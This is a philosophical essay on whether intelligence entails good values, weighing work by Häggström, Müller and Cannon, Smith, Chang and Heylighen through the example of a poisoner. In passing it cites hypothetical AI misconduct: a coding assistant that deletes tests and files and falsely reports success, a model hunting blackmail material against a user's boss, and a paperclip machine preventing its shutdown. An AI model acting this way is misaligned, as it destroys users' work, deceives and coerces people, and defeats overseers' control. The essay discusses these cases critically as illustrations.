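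Häggström thinks reflection would reliably lead a machine to good goals only if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them makes the agent act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it holds, but does not claim to refute it. He also admits that his argument is slightly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligent machine can have a stable final goal.

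Müller and Cannon can fairly reply that people do change their final goals, even when no one bribes them. The piano student came to love music without first calculating that this would impress her guests. So Häggström has not shown that every intelligent agent would judge a new goal only by its old one.

But the case for AI risk does not need that conclusion. It can use the broad sense of "intelligence" throughout if its second premise is only that an agent that can reflect on its goals may still have goals that are terrible for us. The poisoner, for example, can widen her view as far as any general can, has considered whether the death is worth bringing about, and still wants it. To defeat this weaker premise, Müller and Cannon would have to show that reflection reliably improves goals, but they show only that it can change them. This seems to be the strongest reply to their paper, though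 the weaker premise supports only the conclusion that there is some risk, not that disaster is likely.

### Reckoning and judgment

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence: Reckoning and Judgment* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith calls the richer concept "judgment". He uses the word for dispassionate thought that rests on ethical commitment and is appropriate to the situation, and distinguishes it from "reckoning", or calculation, at which computers excel.

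A program that looks for tumours on scans may be right more often than any doctor and still, in Smith's view, be only reckoning. A doctor with judgment understands that the scan is of a patient, that the patient may be healthy whatever the scan seems to show, and that it matters whether they are. Smith thinks a system that does not care whether it is right or wrong does not really understand what its symbols refer to. He did not rule out a machine with judgment, but he did not think the methods of his day would produce one. Like Weizenbaum, he warned against giving machines work that requires more than calculation.

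Smith's contrast distinguishes the program from the doctor better than it distinguishes a poisoner from a doctor. The poisoner knows that her notes on doses refer to a real man, and she cares very much whether they are correct, so she has much of what Smith thinks computers lack. If she still lacks judgment, it must be because her commitments are not ethical, which is a different deficiency from failing to understand what symbols refer to.

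### Two papers from 2026

Chang and Heylighen disagree about whether intelligence can come without the right values. Chang treats wisdom as something engineers have to add to an intelligent system, while Heylighen argues that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden".

One of Chang's examples is a programming assistant whose user tells it to clean up a codebase. The assistant deletes the tests and some inconvenient files and reports success. Chang says it was intelligent enough to carry out the instruction but not wise enough to know what to leave alone. Chang's remedy is a layer of control that makes the system consider, before it acts, how far ahead to count the consequences, whose interests to count, and what it could not undo.

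Chang anticipates the objection that a more intelligent system would consider these things anyway. The example does not answer it very well, because no programmer who asks for a tidy codebase wants to lose the tests. The assistant may have misunderstood the request, which would be a failure of intelligence in the ordinary sense. Chang concedes that the boundary between intelligence and wisdom is not sharp, and offers no experiments on whether the extra layer works.

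The poisoner is a better argument for separating the two, but she also shows that the three considerations achieve little alone. She looks years ahead, knows exactly whom the poison will affect, and wants the death partly because nobody can undo it. In Chang's design, a further check on whether an action is morally admissible would have to stop her. This check depends on rules people have set through legitimate institutions, so it would be only as good as their judgement about ends.

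Heylighen starts from biology. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous, and its eyes pick out predators and food from a background it mostly ignores. Without such filters, an agent would face too many possibilities to search. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, has 30<sup>60</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, possible sequences of moves.

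But the preferences that narrow the search do not have to be morally good. A chess program can avoid most of those sequences by preferring positions in which it keeps its queen, which is not a moral preference. A set of preferences can be selfish even if it is far richer than the one chess requires, as Heylighen could say it must be in the real world. He says that natural selection promotes selfishness and a drive for dominance, and he mentions poisonings among the results. So if evolved intelligence is full of values, they are values that helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, and the poisoner's hatred may be one of them.

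Heylighen is more optimistic about language models. A model asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is …" will almost certainly write something like "morally wrong", because that is how people usually continue such a sentence. Heylighen thinks that, for the same reason, a model asked to increase paperclip production would never suggest using human flesh.

The conclusion may be right about that suggestion, but good answers of this kind are weak evidence of good aims. A poisoner would complete the sentence the same way if a policeman asked her to. Heylighen also accepts that criminals may ask models for help, and that a model trying to save its user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss, and relies on further training to prevent such things. If the values in human writing were enough to make a model good, it would need little of that training.

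*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes writers on AI risk for defending orthogonality only as a theoretical possibility and then treating it as a reason to expect hostile machines. The criticism is fair, and Heylighen's account of how developers train language models is relevant to what we should expect. But even on that account, the models have good values because of what people wrote and which answers they rewarded. A model trained on different texts and rewarded for different answers could acquire different values, and it would still have enough of them to direct its attention.

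### What a richer concept would change

If a standards committee reserved the word "intelligent" for systems that judge ends well, the paperclip machine would no longer qualify, but it could still predict what its makers will do, obtain more steel and prevent anyone from switching it off. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that a highly capable machine with only instrumental intelligence could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly.

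The committee's decision might still affect what people do. A hospital that buys an "intelligent" system may assume that the system will notice when a plan to free beds is cruel, and a stricter use of the word could prevent that mistake. The decision could also influence what developers test. Chang points out that there are benchmarks for intelligence but at best a collection of cases for wisdom. The committee might ask a system to reduce a care home's costs, and mark it down if its plan left frail residents alone all night. Developers who wanted the title would then train their systems to avoid such plans, which might make the systems safer. But that improvement would come from the training, which developers could do under the heading of "wisdom" without changing what anyone means by "intelligence".
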